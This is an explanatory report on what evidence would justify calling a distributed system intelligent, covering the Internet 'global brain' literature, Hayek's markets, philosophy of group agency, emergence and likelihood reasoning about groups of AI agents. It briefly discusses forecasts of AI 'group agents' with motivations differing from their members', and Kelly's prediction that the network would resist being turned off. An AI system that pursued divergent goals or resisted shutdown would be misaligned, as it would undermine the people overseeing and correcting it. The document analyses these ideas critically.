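# Standards of evidence for claiming that intelligence has emerged in a distributed system

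## What it means to call a distributed system intelligent

A distributed system consists of many parts that act on local information and affect one another, with no part holding all the information. Ant colonies, stock exchanges and computer networks are examples. Since the 1990s, people have claimed that some of these systems have become intelligent as wholes, beyond any intelligence their parts have. At first these claims were usually about the Internet. More recently they have been about groups of AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, use tools and take actions towards a task. In this report, "group" means the whole system being judged, and "member" means any one of its parts, whether a person, an insect, a trader or an AI agent.

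The word "intelligent" covers several different claims in this debate, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

### Three examples

About 6 billion people, three-quarters of the world's population, used the Internet in 2025, according to *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025), a press release from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Their computers exchange data in small packets, which machines in the middle of the network pass along. Nobody owns the whole network or controls it from a centre. Carpenter (1996) wrote in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, a statement from the engineers who oversaw its design, that "the intelligence is end to end rather than hidden in the network". "Intelligence" here has a narrow engineering meaning, which is that the computers at the edges should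 handle jobs such as recovering lost data or keeping a message secret, and the network between them should store as little as possible about any exchange. A claim that the Internet thinks therefore has to be mainly about the people and computers at the ends and what happens when the network joins them. The phrase "global brain" refers to that combination.

A market shows more clearly why someone might call a distributed system intelligent. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described what happens when tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. The few people who learn of the change act on it, and the price rises. Manufacturers who know only that tin costs more use less of it or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes scarcer too, so its users also economise. Tens of thousands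 of people end up using tin more sparingly, though hardly any of them know why it is scarce. Hayek observed that a single mind holding all the scattered information might have arrived at the same solution. He compared the price system to a telecommunications system, and did not conclude that the market has a mind.

For the third example, suppose a company gives a programming job to a dozen AI agents. One divides up the work, several write code, and others run tests and report problems. Each sees only part of the conversation. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) contrasts such groups with animal collectives, whose members respond to simple stimuli. AI agents coordinate in ordinary language, and each can understand a task and reason about it.

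*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that general intelligence may first arise in a "patchwork" of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) begins with agents that are already generally intelligent, and suggests that many of them could form "group agents", such as fully automated corporations, whose representations and motivations differ from those of their members. Unlike the first forecast, which is about a group's capabilities, this one is partly about its motivations.

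### Four claims, and a fifth

At least four claims travel under the one word.

| Claim | For a market | For a group of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The group performs well | Tin goes where it is most useful | The program works |
| The whole has structure its members lack | Prices in many places move together in a pattern that no trader planned | The agents' contributions fit one another because of what passed between them |
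| The whole has goals | The market itself pursues some outcome and works around obstacles to it | The group pursues an aim, and treating it as one agent predicts what it does next |
| The whole understands something | The market grasps why tin is scarce | The group grasps why the design works and could adapt it to a new purpose |

These claims are listed from weakest to strongest, each ascribing something more mind-like to the whole than the one before. (The technology writer Kevin Kelly graded claims about the Internet in a similar way in *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, from a manufactured superorganism up to a conscious one.) But a stronger claim can be true of a system when a weaker one is not, and the reverse. A hundred people who guess separately at the number of sweets in a jar may produce an excellent average with no structure among them, while a traffic jam has plenty of structure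 and performs badly.

Performance is the easiest of the four to observe. In the loose sense, collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems; in the strict sense, the group solves them better than its best member could alone. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that saying a team solved a problem implies only that several agents together brought the solution about, not that the team is a further agent. This holds even if no member could have solved the problem alone. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) similarly distinguishes capability from intelligence. A calculator is highly capable at arithmetic, but it cannot see an analogy between two of its functions or adapt one of them to a new use.

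The second claim concerns organisation. In a flock, each bird avoids hitting its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to the others, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) examines when a set of AI agents is an integrated collective rather than a mere collection. It looks for synergy, which is information about an outcome that the members carry jointly and that none carries alone. Finding synergy would show that the members form a whole in some useful sense, but would not settle whether that whole pursues a goal.

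Attributing goals to a system requires a definition of an agent. The philosopher Christian List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, offers a functional one, which depends only on how a system works, not on what it is made of. An agent has states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it would have the world be, and a capacity to act on the second in light of the first. Even a thermostat arguably meets this definition, though List adds that describing it this way is of little use when a simple mechanical explanation is available. The shoppers in a supermarket at a given moment do not meet it, because nothing organises them. List thinks that firms, courts and even states do, partly because successful economic theories treat a firm as a single decision-maker. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Two people carrying a piano downstairs share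 an intention, but each of them has it, so there is no need to attribute it to the pair as a separate agent.

Understanding is harder to define. Krakauer and colleagues come close when they describe intelligence as doing more with less. For example, a physicist who has grasped the inverse square law can apply that one compact idea to gravity, electrostatics and sound. By this measure, a system can perform well without any understanding. The price of tin reflects its scarcity, and the market adjusts, but the price contains no information about the cause of the scarcity. Hayek considered it a virtue of the system that it doesn't need to.

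A fifth claim is that the system is conscious, which the other four claims do not establish. A system is conscious in the relevant sense if there is something it is like to be that system. List grants that an organisation such as the FBI can be aware of a fact, in the sense that it can access, report and act on the information. This does not settle whether the FBI feels anything, because one can describe without contradiction a being that performs all these functions and experiences nothing. Inferring experience from function requires a further principle connecting the two, and philosophers disagree about which principle is right. List relies on a contested theory that ties consciousness to the integration of information, and tentatively concludes that groups have no experience. List is responding to Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably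 conscious.

Not everyone accepts that the fifth claim can be set aside. Overgaard (2019), in *Can groups believe that p?*, reports an argument he developed with Alessandro Salice that a state is a belief only if its owner is disposed to bring its content to mind in a conscious judgement. If that is right, a football team without a consciousness of its own has no beliefs in the literal sense. A reader who agrees should take the third and fourth claims only in a functional sense, as claims about how a group represents the world and acts on it. Observation can bear on these functional claims whichever view of belief is correct.

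### Weak and strong emergence

People who call a whole intelligent usually add that its intelligence is emergent. A property is emergent when the whole has it, no member has it, and it arises from how the members interact. The last condition is needed because if emergence meant only that a whole has properties its parts lack, file cabinets and decks of cards would have emergent properties too, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence*.

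Writers on AI often use "emergence" to mean an ability that appears suddenly as language models grow, or one that nobody trained them to have. On a test of three-digit addition, for instance, a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues object that a claim of emergence requires a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what it will do, whether or not the ability appeared suddenly. Engineers, for example, use bulk quantities such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, and ignore the individual molecules. Economists use interest rates and unemployment in a similar way, with less success.

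The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) gave the definition that has proved most useful for the modest kind of emergence. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be worked out from the rules that govern the parts and from outside conditions, such as the starting arrangement, but only by simulating the rules step by step.

Bedau's main illustration is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. Under these rules alone, a five-cell pattern called the glider travels diagonally across the grid, moving one cell every four steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, expands rapidly and throws off gliders. For a long time it looks as though it might grow for ever, but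 it settles down after 1,103 steps, into a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find that out is to let the game run. Patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary pattern will ever stabilise.

Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, summarise weak emergence as predictability combined with incompressibility. This is compatible with the demand for a shorter description because the two ideas apply to different things. There is no shortcut from the rules to the R pentomino's final state, but once a glider has appeared, a single line describes where it will go, without mentioning births and deaths.

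Strong emergence is a far more radical idea. Chalmers, who set it out in 2002 and again in *Strong and weak emergence* (2006), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about the lower level, so that no simulation, however complete, would reveal it. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Economic facts do not qualify, because a being who knew all the physical facts, and all the facts about who is conscious of what, could work them out. Bedau criticizes a slightly different version, in which the whole exerts a causal power that does not come from the activity of its parts. He calls that "uncomfortably like magic".

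None of the four claims needs strong emergence. Performance, structure, and goals and understanding in the functional sense all concern how a system works, and a complete enough simulation of the members and their interactions would reproduce them. The weakest claim may not need emergence at all, since the average of a hundred separate guesses follows by arithmetic. Showing that an ant colony's behaviour follows from the rules its ants obey therefore does not refute the claim that the colony is intelligent, because weakly emergent behaviour does follow from such rules. A group's behaviour being unforeseen is also only weak evidence of intelligence, since the Game of Life produces many weakly emergent patterns, including gliders, which are not intelligent.

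### When the members are already intelligent

The cells in the Game of Life have no intelligence, so anything clever in a pattern must come from the arrangement of the cells or from the person who chose it. But the members of markets, the Internet and groups of AI agents can already reason, so we should expect intelligent output from these systems whether or not the whole adds anything to what its members can do.

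In *The Search for Internet Intelligence* (2011), a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly wrote that any search for intelligence on the Internet must first filter out the "background signals of human intelligence". Astronomers looking for life elsewhere can treat any orderly signal as significant because they find no others in the sky, but ordinary Internet traffic is full of orderly signals. Kelly thought that defining intelligence was an even harder problem, and that nobody could do the filtering without solving it.

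Krakauer and colleagues make a similar argument from the theory of emergence. In physics and chemistry, complex behaviour can come from simple parts following simple rules. Economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which take in large amounts of structure from their surroundings, so their complicated behaviour may reflect complicated input. They argue that large-scale behaviour alone cannot justify a claim of emergence in such systems, and that one must also identify the local mechanism that produces the behaviour.

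In *Against Group Cognitive States*, the philosopher Robert Rupert uses this difficulty to argue against group minds. Suppose we say that "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system", and the company has hired Sally to work on it. Committee members discussed her and voted, someone sent the letter, and someone else arranged her pay. These people's thoughts and actions, together with the documents they exchanged, seem to explain everything that happened, so a further intention belonging to Microsoft itself would add nothing to the explanation.

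One could object that the same reasoning would deny Sally intentions, since her neurons explain what she does. Rupert replies that people have independent evidence of their own mental states. He also argues that explaining Sally by her neurons replaces psychology with another science, which would describe only clumsily the patterns that psychology captures, whereas explaining Microsoft by its employees still uses psychology but posits fewer minds. This is a good reason to distrust arguments that go straight from a group's clever output to a group mind. It is a weaker objection to a group-level description that predicts what no manageable account of the individuals could, and Rupert himself treats the question as empirical. Bryce Huebner, who believes in some collective minds, is cautious in much the same way. According to Wringe's review of Huebner's 2014 book *Macrocognition*, one of his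 rules is to posit no collective mental state where the members' own capacities are of the same kind as the capacity ascribed to the group.

Claims about groups of AI agents are especially likely to credit the group with intelligence that belongs to its members. An ant can't do most of what a colony does on its own, but one AI agent can often do a fair amount of what a dozen do. The agents may also be copies of a single model, in which case they will tend to agree even without communicating. If a dozen agents deliver a working program and a clear explanation of its design, the program shows that the group performed well. But one capable agent might have written the same program, and a single agent probably wrote the explanation.

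## Claims about a global brain since the 1990s and the evidence offered

People have compared societies to living bodies since ancient times, but for a long time the comparison did not extend to the brain. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who based his sociology on the comparison, thought it failed there because one part of an animal does the feeling and thinking, whereas every member of a society is conscious and no part specialises in feeling or thinking. Heylighen (2011), in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, remarks that Spencer had no notion of a worldwide information network. Once such a network existed, several people proposed that it served as society's brain, but their evidence was mostly resemblances between the network and a brain, with very few measurements.

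### Arguing from the brain

The phrase "global brain" comes from the British physicist Peter Russell, who argued in a 1982 book that humanity would become one when enough people were closely enough connected. Two books published in 1994 carried similar ideas into the Internet age. In one of them, *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of the magazine Wired, wrote that a "global mind" was emerging from telephones, computers and human brains. In a passage recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he added that people will be unconscious of what this mind ponders, because the design of a mind does not let its parts understand the whole. Kelly offered no evidence in that passage, and his addition makes it harder to ask for any, because if people can't notice the mind they belong to, their failure to notice one doesn't count against it.

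The French philosopher Pierre Lévy's *Collective Intelligence* was more practical. It argued that networks should help people find and combine what they know, because everyone knows something but nobody knows everything. This was mainly a political and cultural programme, and researchers have since adopted the term "collective intelligence" for something they measure in experiments on human groups.

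Mayer-Kress and Barczys (1995), in *The Global Brain as an Emergent Structure from the Worldwide Computing Network*, asked how anyone would detect a global brain. To count as one, the network had to organise itself and process information at a higher level than any individual can. The second condition does not distinguish a global brain from an ordinary organisation, since an aircraft manufacturer already meets it.

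Mayer-Kress and Barczys started from Russell's argument when they claimed that a global brain might soon appear. Russell had observed that new levels of organisation tend to arise when about 10 billion units become tightly but flexibly linked. A simple bacterium has about that many atoms, and the human cortex has about that many neurons. The world had 5.7 billion people in 1994, which Mayer-Kress and Barczys considered close enough to be interesting. But two examples are not many, and the figure for the bacterium leaves out its water, which according to a footnote comes to another 40 billion molecules. Heylighen later called the whole argument a coarse analogy and objected that the brain has nearer 100 billion neurons. That objection is a little unfair, since the original figure was for the cortex alone. A more serious problem is that nobody had explained why the number should matter. Mayer-Kress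 and Barczys added that the density and type of connections and the level of activity would also matter, but they gave no threshold for any of these.

They proposed signs to look for. When an animal perceives something, the electrical activity of large groups of its neurons briefly synchronises, so a developing global brain should also show brief periods of synchronised activity. Human brain waves spread over a wider range of frequencies as a child grows up, so network traffic should also spread over a wider range as a global brain develops. They compared a recording of human brain activity with a week's traffic on one link of the American research network.

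Both signs would appear in a network that was only getting busier. Traffic synchronises when millions of people log on after breakfast or when news breaks, and a wider variety of uses would produce a wider variety of rhythms. Mayer-Kress and Barczys admitted that it was unclear what "synchronous activity" meant for the Internet, and suggested that it might even consist of coincidences in political or scientific ideas. They also acknowledged that their only basis was an imperfect analogy with the brain.

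### A web designed to learn

The most concrete proposal came from Brussels. In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) wanted to turn the metaphor into a three-step model that engineers could build.

A link between two web pages is treated as an association between two ideas, like the associations in human memory. In 1996, web authors added these links by hand, and each knew only a tiny part of what was available.

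The network then adjusts the links according to use. Heylighen and Bollen applied to pages Donald Hebb's rule, long used by psychologists and neuroscientists, that connections between neurons that are active together grow stronger. Links that many readers follow gain strength, and the others weaken relative to them. The network also adds trial links. If readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, it adds a direct link from A to C and one back from B to A. Readers who find a trial link useful will follow it and so strengthen it.

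Finally, the network finds answers to questions by spreading activation. Each page that matches the question starts with a value and passes it along its links in proportion to their strength. A page adds up the activation it receives from different links, and the process repeats until a good answer stands out or the activation dies away. Suppose that "dog" and "disease" each start with a value of 1, and that their links to a page on veterinary medicine have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5. The page scores 1.1 and ranks above a page whose only link is one of strength 0.9 from "dog". Heylighen and Bollen's own example was an owner whose dog keeps licking the mirror. A keyword search might find nothing, but activation would spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and turn up documents about animals that like to touch glass.

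All this was a design for a more intelligent web. Its inventors did not think they had discovered intelligence in the existing one, which in their view could not learn without people to add the links. Bollen and Heylighen (1996) put it more bluntly in a companion paper, *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, writing that the web "evolves, but does not adapt" and is no more than the sum of its parts.

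The same paper describes a test that remains the best evidence in this early literature. Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent English nouns and linked them with small random strengths. A volunteer on the Internet saw one noun above the ten nouns most strongly linked to it, chose the one they thought was most closely associated with it, and repeated the process from that noun. Each choice added 1 to the strength of the link followed. If the volunteer had gone from noun A to B and then to C, the direct link from A to C also gained 0.5. In the second of two runs, each choice also added 0.3 to the reverse link. About 600 people took part in each run, making about ten choices each.

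The network organised itself quickly. The word "mind" began with links to "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 600 choices across the whole network, its top three links were to "thought", "idea" and "research", and after 4,200, "knowledge" had replaced "research". By the end of the second run, the words had formed nine clusters, most of them easy to name. One held "age", "century", "evening", "week" and other words for time. The clusters from the two runs overlapped by 76%, although the runs had different random starts and mostly different volunteers. In *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*, Bollen and Heylighen later reported a correlation of 0.58 between the two final networks.

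So simple local rules can produce a sensible structure that nobody planned, but this does not show that the structure contains anything its users lacked. When the experimenters put the trained network back online, they told visitors to choose a word with a clear and intuitive association and to avoid very personal ones, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Adaptive Hypertext Experiment*. Any fluent speaker of English could have linked "mind" to "thought". The experimenters did not compare the network with a list made by one fluent speaker, or with a plain count of votes.

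At least six of the 20 strongest links in the second run first gained strength from the rules for guessing links, before volunteers started choosing them, which is the best sign that the network itself contributed something. But the network also had distortions. People tended to choose from the top of the list, which kept popular links popular, and most paths led into a cluster of words about knowledge and thinking, so links for words outside it developed poorly.

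Bollen and Heylighen also replaced the volunteers with a program whose associations they knew exactly, and let it train 20 networks. The results correlated at 0.82 with the program's associations. They had hoped for this, since they wanted a web that matched its readers' ideas, but it means that the better the method worked, the more closely the network reproduced what its users already knew. They did not measure whether anybody found information faster, and they noted that the web could not adopt the system without changes to the protocol that servers and browsers use.

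### From a smarter web to a superorganism

The American mathematician Ben Goertzel proposed a "WorldWideBrain" in 1996, according to Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*. Goertzel's longer essay, *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, called the existing Internet the larval form of a new kind of organism. His practical argument was that no single computer of the time could match a brain's computing power, but all the computers on the web together might, and the network would keep improving as their owners replaced them. He did not think computing power was enough. Clever programs would not form a web mind without the right organisation, just as pieces of cortex wired together at random would not make a working brain.

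Goertzel took his account of the right organisation from his own theory of mind, in which many small processes recognise patterns and transform one another, arranged in both a hierarchy and a network of associations. He wrote that the existing web had little of this structure, and described software, WebMind, that would supply it. He conceded that nobody had demonstrated the theory empirically "in any specific and definitive way", though he thought it consistent with everything known about the mind. His argument was circular, because he promised that WebMind would display true intelligence according to the criteria of the same theory. A sceptic about the theory would therefore learn little from a WebMind that met them.

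Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, widened the subject from the web to society as a whole. The model treats global society as a living system because it produces its own components, with people and machines making more people and machines. Factories and transport form its metabolism, and the Internet is an embryonic brain. Heylighen described humanity as more like a sponge or slime mould, whose cells can live alone or together, than an ant colony. He said the issue was how far it is *useful* to model society as if it were an organism. A model can be useful without being literally true, so its usefulness is not evidence that society has a mind.

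The model did yield forecasts for the following decades, including an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers and a global consensus about values and standards. Companies had commercial reasons to build the first two whether or not they belonged to an organism. Consensus about values is a bolder forecast. If no consensus formed, that would count against the model, but trade and shared media could produce one even if the model were wrong.

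By 2011 Heylighen was criticising most of the field, including his own earlier sources. He sorted it into three traditions and found a fault in each. Organicists see society as a living body and tend to overlook conflict. Encyclopedists, such as the novelist H. G. Wells with his plan for a "world brain", want to gather all knowledge into one system and underestimate how hard knowledge is to unify. Emergentists, including Russell and Mayer-Kress, expect enough communication to produce a higher level of consciousness but never explain how. Heylighen also concluded from evolutionary biology that humanity was not yet a superorganism, because people compete and take advantage of one another's efforts. His research group still studies the subject, helped by a large donation that paid for a Global Brain Institute. CLEA, the Brussels centre that houses it, describes the global brain as a "guiding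 metaphor".

### Kelly's four levels

Kelly returned to the idea in a 2008 essay on The Technium, this time looking for a falsifiable claim and evidence for it. He claimed that all the world's connected computing devices form a "superorganism of computation" with its own emergent behaviour. He divided the claim into four levels, which he also saw as stages of development, and guessed that the network had passed through the first two and was entering the third.

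| Level | Evidence Kelly cited | What Kelly predicted |
|---|---|---|
| I. Manufactured superorganism | A clear boundary (whatever is online is inside); growth of about 66% a year; servers that use 11 watts per kilogram, against 1 to 10 for living cells | Continued growth; data flows that follow daily use; power use per kilogram close to an organism's |
| II. Autonomous superorganism | Power-law traffic; feedback that relieves congestion; attacks by networks of hijacked computers | Within a decade, more power-law patterns, more stabilising feedback, more autonomous traffic management |
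| III. Autonomous and smart | Google and Amazon learning from their users, and drawing in energy, talent and money | More languages learned, questions answered, actions anticipated, money processed and wealth created; harder to turn off |
| IV. Autonomous and conscious | Possibly, malformed data packets of unknown origin | An active, controlling map of itself, and a sense of "otherness" |

Kelly later called the rival explanation a "mega-toaster", an enormous machine with no interesting emergent properties. A prediction helps decide between the two only if it is more likely to come true if the system is a superorganism than if it is a mega-toaster. Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio.

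The predictions for level I fail this test completely. People were buying more devices every year and using them mostly while awake, so the network would grow, and traffic in each region would rise by day and fall at night. As for metabolism, a two-kilogram laptop that draws 20 watts uses as much power per kilogram as living tissue.

Level II has the most technical evidence. Telephone calls used to arrive in a pattern that averaged out over time, whereas Internet traffic comes in bursts at every scale, from fractions of a second to hours. Kelly suggested that this change might indicate greater autonomy, but warned against making too much of it yet. A simpler explanation is that most files are small and a few are enormous. The computer scientists Mark Crovella and Azer Bestavros showed in the 1990s that adding up many transfers of such files produces bursts of this kind. The network does use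 feedback, but engineers designed it. A sending computer slows down when packets go missing, much as a thermostat turns off the heating. Attacks by hijacked computers are odd evidence for self-government, because Kelly himself describes a master computer directing them. A growing network needs better traffic control in any case, so all three predictions would hold even for a network with no autonomy.

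Kelly's level III predictions were largely right. Online services translate more languages and answer far more questions than they did in 2008. But these predictions are about performance, and companies made them come true by hiring engineers and building data centres. Kelly wrote that the cloud "seeks sources of energy" and attracts the smartest people on earth, but the evidence equally supports saying that Google's managers do these things. Kelly also predicted that the network would be hard to turn off, which is true of the electricity grid too. This would be stronger evidence if the network resisted shutdown without anyone's help.

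The evidence for level IV came from a study of about 300 million packets in 2002. A very small share were malformed, and the researchers could not trace about 5% of those to hackers or software bugs. Kelly wrote that unknown hackers or bugs might be responsible, but that a malformed packet might also be "an emergent signal" created by the network itself. Almost any attempt to classify so many items leaves some unexplained. The packets would be evidence for a mind only if someone specified what packets a mind should produce and then found them.

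The prediction for this level is the most interesting in the essay because Kelly proposed an intervention to test it, which was to disturb the network's map of itself and see whether the rest is disturbed. But an ordinary network could pass this test. Routers keep tables of the paths by which data can reach other networks, and together these tables form a distributed, constantly changing map. In February 2008, a false entry from Pakistan's telephone company spread through these tables and made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours. Only the "sense of otherness" goes beyond what an ordinary network needs, and Kelly did not say how to measure it.

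### Looking for anomalies

Kelly's 2011 call for a search for Internet intelligence, posted on The Technium, named the neuroscientist David Eagleman as "co-conspirator". Kelly was more cautious than in his earlier essay. He now thought it improbable that such an intelligence already existed, and he withdrew one of his earlier signs of intelligence. He reasoned that a clever animal gathers resources and resists being killed because its ancestors had to, but the Internet has no such ancestry, so an intelligent Internet might not care whether anybody turned it off.

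The manifesto asked for "falsifiable and scientific evidence" and invited computer scientists to sign up. It also asked sceptics to name the minimum proof that would convince them. Kelly offered no method beyond looking for anomalies in the network's signals as a start, and no detection followed. Three years later, Kelly's *Technium Unbound* (2014) still presented the world's phones, chips, cables and minds as a single organism with its own behaviour and character.

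The psychologist Roger Nelson had already started a worldwide search for anomalies, though it concerned human minds rather than computers. His Global Consciousness Project, which began at Princeton in 1998, tested whether a state of mind shared by large numbers of people affects physical random number generators. Several dozen of these devices around the world each produced 200 random bits a second. On average, half the bits should be ones, so each device should report a total near 100.

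Nelson and his colleagues chose events that would hold many people's attention, such as terrorist attacks, disasters, New Year celebrations and mass meditations. They set a start and end time for each event before examining the data. The usual test combined the deviations of all the devices in each second, squared the result and added up the squares over the event. The sum is high if the devices tend to deviate in the same direction at the same moment. The project then pooled the events into one score, which by the end of 2015 covered about 500 events and was more than seven standard deviations above what chance predicts. A score that high would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times. The average effect per event was only about a third of a standard deviation, far too small to detect in any single event.

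When such a small effect is added up so many times, even a slight bias in choosing events and time windows can distort the result. If an analyst can pick the best of ten independent windows, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test by luck is about 40%. Edwin May and James Spottiswoode, themselves parapsychologists, examined the data for 11 September 2001, the project's most famous case. They found no significant change during the attacks and concluded that the reported deviation depended on the window the project chose. The project fixed the window in advance for its formal tests, which guards against picking the best one afterwards. But this does not provide a rule for which events count as global or when they begin and end, and a few people made those decisions for 17 years.

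Peter Bancel, a physicist who had worked on the data with Nelson, reanalysed the full set in *Searching for Global Consciousness* (2017). He accepted that the cumulative deviation was not due to chance. If a worldwide state of mind were acting on the devices, the deviation should depend on features of the events and of the network, but Bancel found that the data did not support this. All his tests favoured what he called a goal-oriented effect, in which the result is tied to the experimenters and their choices, by which he meant a psychic influence. A reader who doubts psychic powers will first look for an unnoticed bias in how the experimenters chose and tested the events.

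## Stating the claim so that observations can count against it

Many of Kelly's predictions would have come true whether or not the Internet was a superorganism, so their success didn't settle the question. Researchers who tried to teach apes human language in the 1960s and 1970s had a similar problem. Washoe, a chimpanzee raised by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned 132 signs of American Sign Language, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". She may have invented a phrase, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that perhaps the most important reason the field failed was that researchers expected to recognize language when they saw it, and never said what would count as language or which more mundane explanations they had to rule out.

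### What to write down first

A judge can avoid this by writing down four things before looking at the evidence: whether the claim is about performance, structure, goals or understanding; where the system's boundary lies; what period the claim covers; and what one would observe if the claim were false. For a dozen AI agents writing a program, the judge might write that the system has the goal of delivering a program that passes its tests, that it includes the agents and their shared message board but not the manager who set the task, and that the claim covers Monday morning to Friday evening. The judge might add that, if the claim is false, the other agents will stop work or carry on with jobs that no longer fit together once someone removes the coordinating agent.

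Without a fixed boundary and period, people can adjust both to save the claim. If the manager turns out to have corrected the plan every evening, a defender could reply that the manager was part of the group all along. That may be a sensible claim about the company, but it is a new one about a different group. Fixing the period stops anyone from picking the one hour when the agents worked well together.

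A claim about goals must also name the goal, because if any goal is allowed, everything counts as an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) shows this mathematically. It represents a goal as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In the main version of its definition, an agent always responds to its circumstances in the way that makes the expected number as high as possible. If a judge may choose a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, even a stone meets this definition, since nothing it could do would score higher. Calling the stone an agent in this sense predicts nothing about its behaviour, so no observation could count against it. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two sets of circumstances. In practice, a judge should name two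 situations in which a group with the stated goal would act differently, and say what it would do in each.

### Six rival explanations

Researchers can't say what they would observe if the claim were false without some idea of what would be true instead. The same six rival explanations come up repeatedly, and more than one may apply to the same group.

| Rival explanation | How it might look in a group of AI agents | What would count against it |
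|---|---|---|
| Hidden human direction | The manager corrects the plan, or shows only the best of ten runs | The result recurs when nobody can intervene or select |
| Built-in design | The software that runs the agents replaces any that fail | The group copes with a problem for which the designers wrote no rule |
| One component doing the work | One agent writes the program while eleven comment | No single agent with the same resources gets the same result |
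| Members with the same training acting alike | Copies of one model settle on the same plan without exchanging a word | The agents agree only when they can communicate |
| Simple pooling | The agents work separately and the majority's answer wins | The group beats a vote among the same agents working separately |
| Chance | One run out of many happens to succeed | The result recurs in fresh runs more often than luck would allow |

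People can direct a system's behaviour without realising it. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers. As Summerfield and colleagues recount, the recordings showed that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Early in the 20th century, a horse called Clever Hans drew crowds because he seemed to do arithmetic by stamping his hoof, but his trainer turned out to be cueing him unknowingly. So a judge can't rule out human direction just by asking the people involved. Terrace also raised the possibility that Nim made signs for things he liked more or less at random until a treat arrived, and Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repetitive demand for an orange.

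Built-in design needs more care, because a group designed to pursue a goal may really pursue it. Design competes instead with the claim that the goal emerged. Krakauer and colleagues point out that people rarely describe engineered systems as emergent, because their designers intended the behaviour. Nobody, by contrast, designed quartz to produce a voltage under pressure. If a company writes a rule that replaces any coordinator that fails, and the group then carries on without its first coordinator, this shows that the rule works, but not that the agents' interactions gave rise to anything.

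Members can also change their behavior at the same time because they are all reacting to the same thing. In Riedl's experiments, AI agents played a guessing game in which they could not talk to one another directly and received only minimal feedback about the group. Agents that get the same feedback may change their guesses at the same moment, so Riedl had to separate such coincidences from contributions that complemented each other.

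### How far one observation should move the odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. The odds on the claim after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. In the table below, the claim is that the dozen agents have a goal as a group. The rival is that they are only imitating how people in teams write and behave, which they learned from human text. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each row starts from odds of 1 to 50.

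| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is imitation | Likelihood ratio | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents call themselves a collective | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 1 to 44 |
| The group keeps to its aim after its coordinator is removed | 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 | 1 to 5 |
| The group loses its aim after its coordinator is removed | 0.4 | 0.94 | about 0.43 | about 1 to 118 |

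The first observation is very likely if the claim is true, but it hardly changes the odds that the claim is true because imitation would produce it almost as often. The second is less likely than the first even if the claim is true, but it is much better evidence because imitators would rarely behave that way. Removing the coordinator is also a fair test, since one result would raise the odds and the other would lower them.

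If all twelve agents call themselves a collective but are copies of one model, their statements are closer to a single observation than to twelve independent ones. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio of 1.125 twelve times, which would bring them to about 1 to 12, would therefore overstate the evidence.

A ratio also compares the claim with only one rival. Suppose that every agent had the aim in its instructions from the start. The agents would then carry on without the coordinator with a probability of, say, 0.9, whether or not the group had a goal of its own. Against that rival, the ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.9, and the same observation lowers the odds from 1 to 50 to 1 to 75. The judge should therefore check the other agents' instructions before removing the coordinator.

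### Surprise as a test of emergence

An early attempt to standardise such judgements came from artificial life, a field whose researchers build and observe simulated creatures and robots. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained that their colleagues used the word "emergence" too freely, and proposed a test for it. "Design, Observation, Surprise!", their 1999 paper, describes the test at greater length and names its three conditions in the title. First, a designer has built the system by specifying local interactions between its components in one language. Second, an observer who fully understands the design describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language. Third, the behaviour surprises the observer because it is not obvious how the design produces it.

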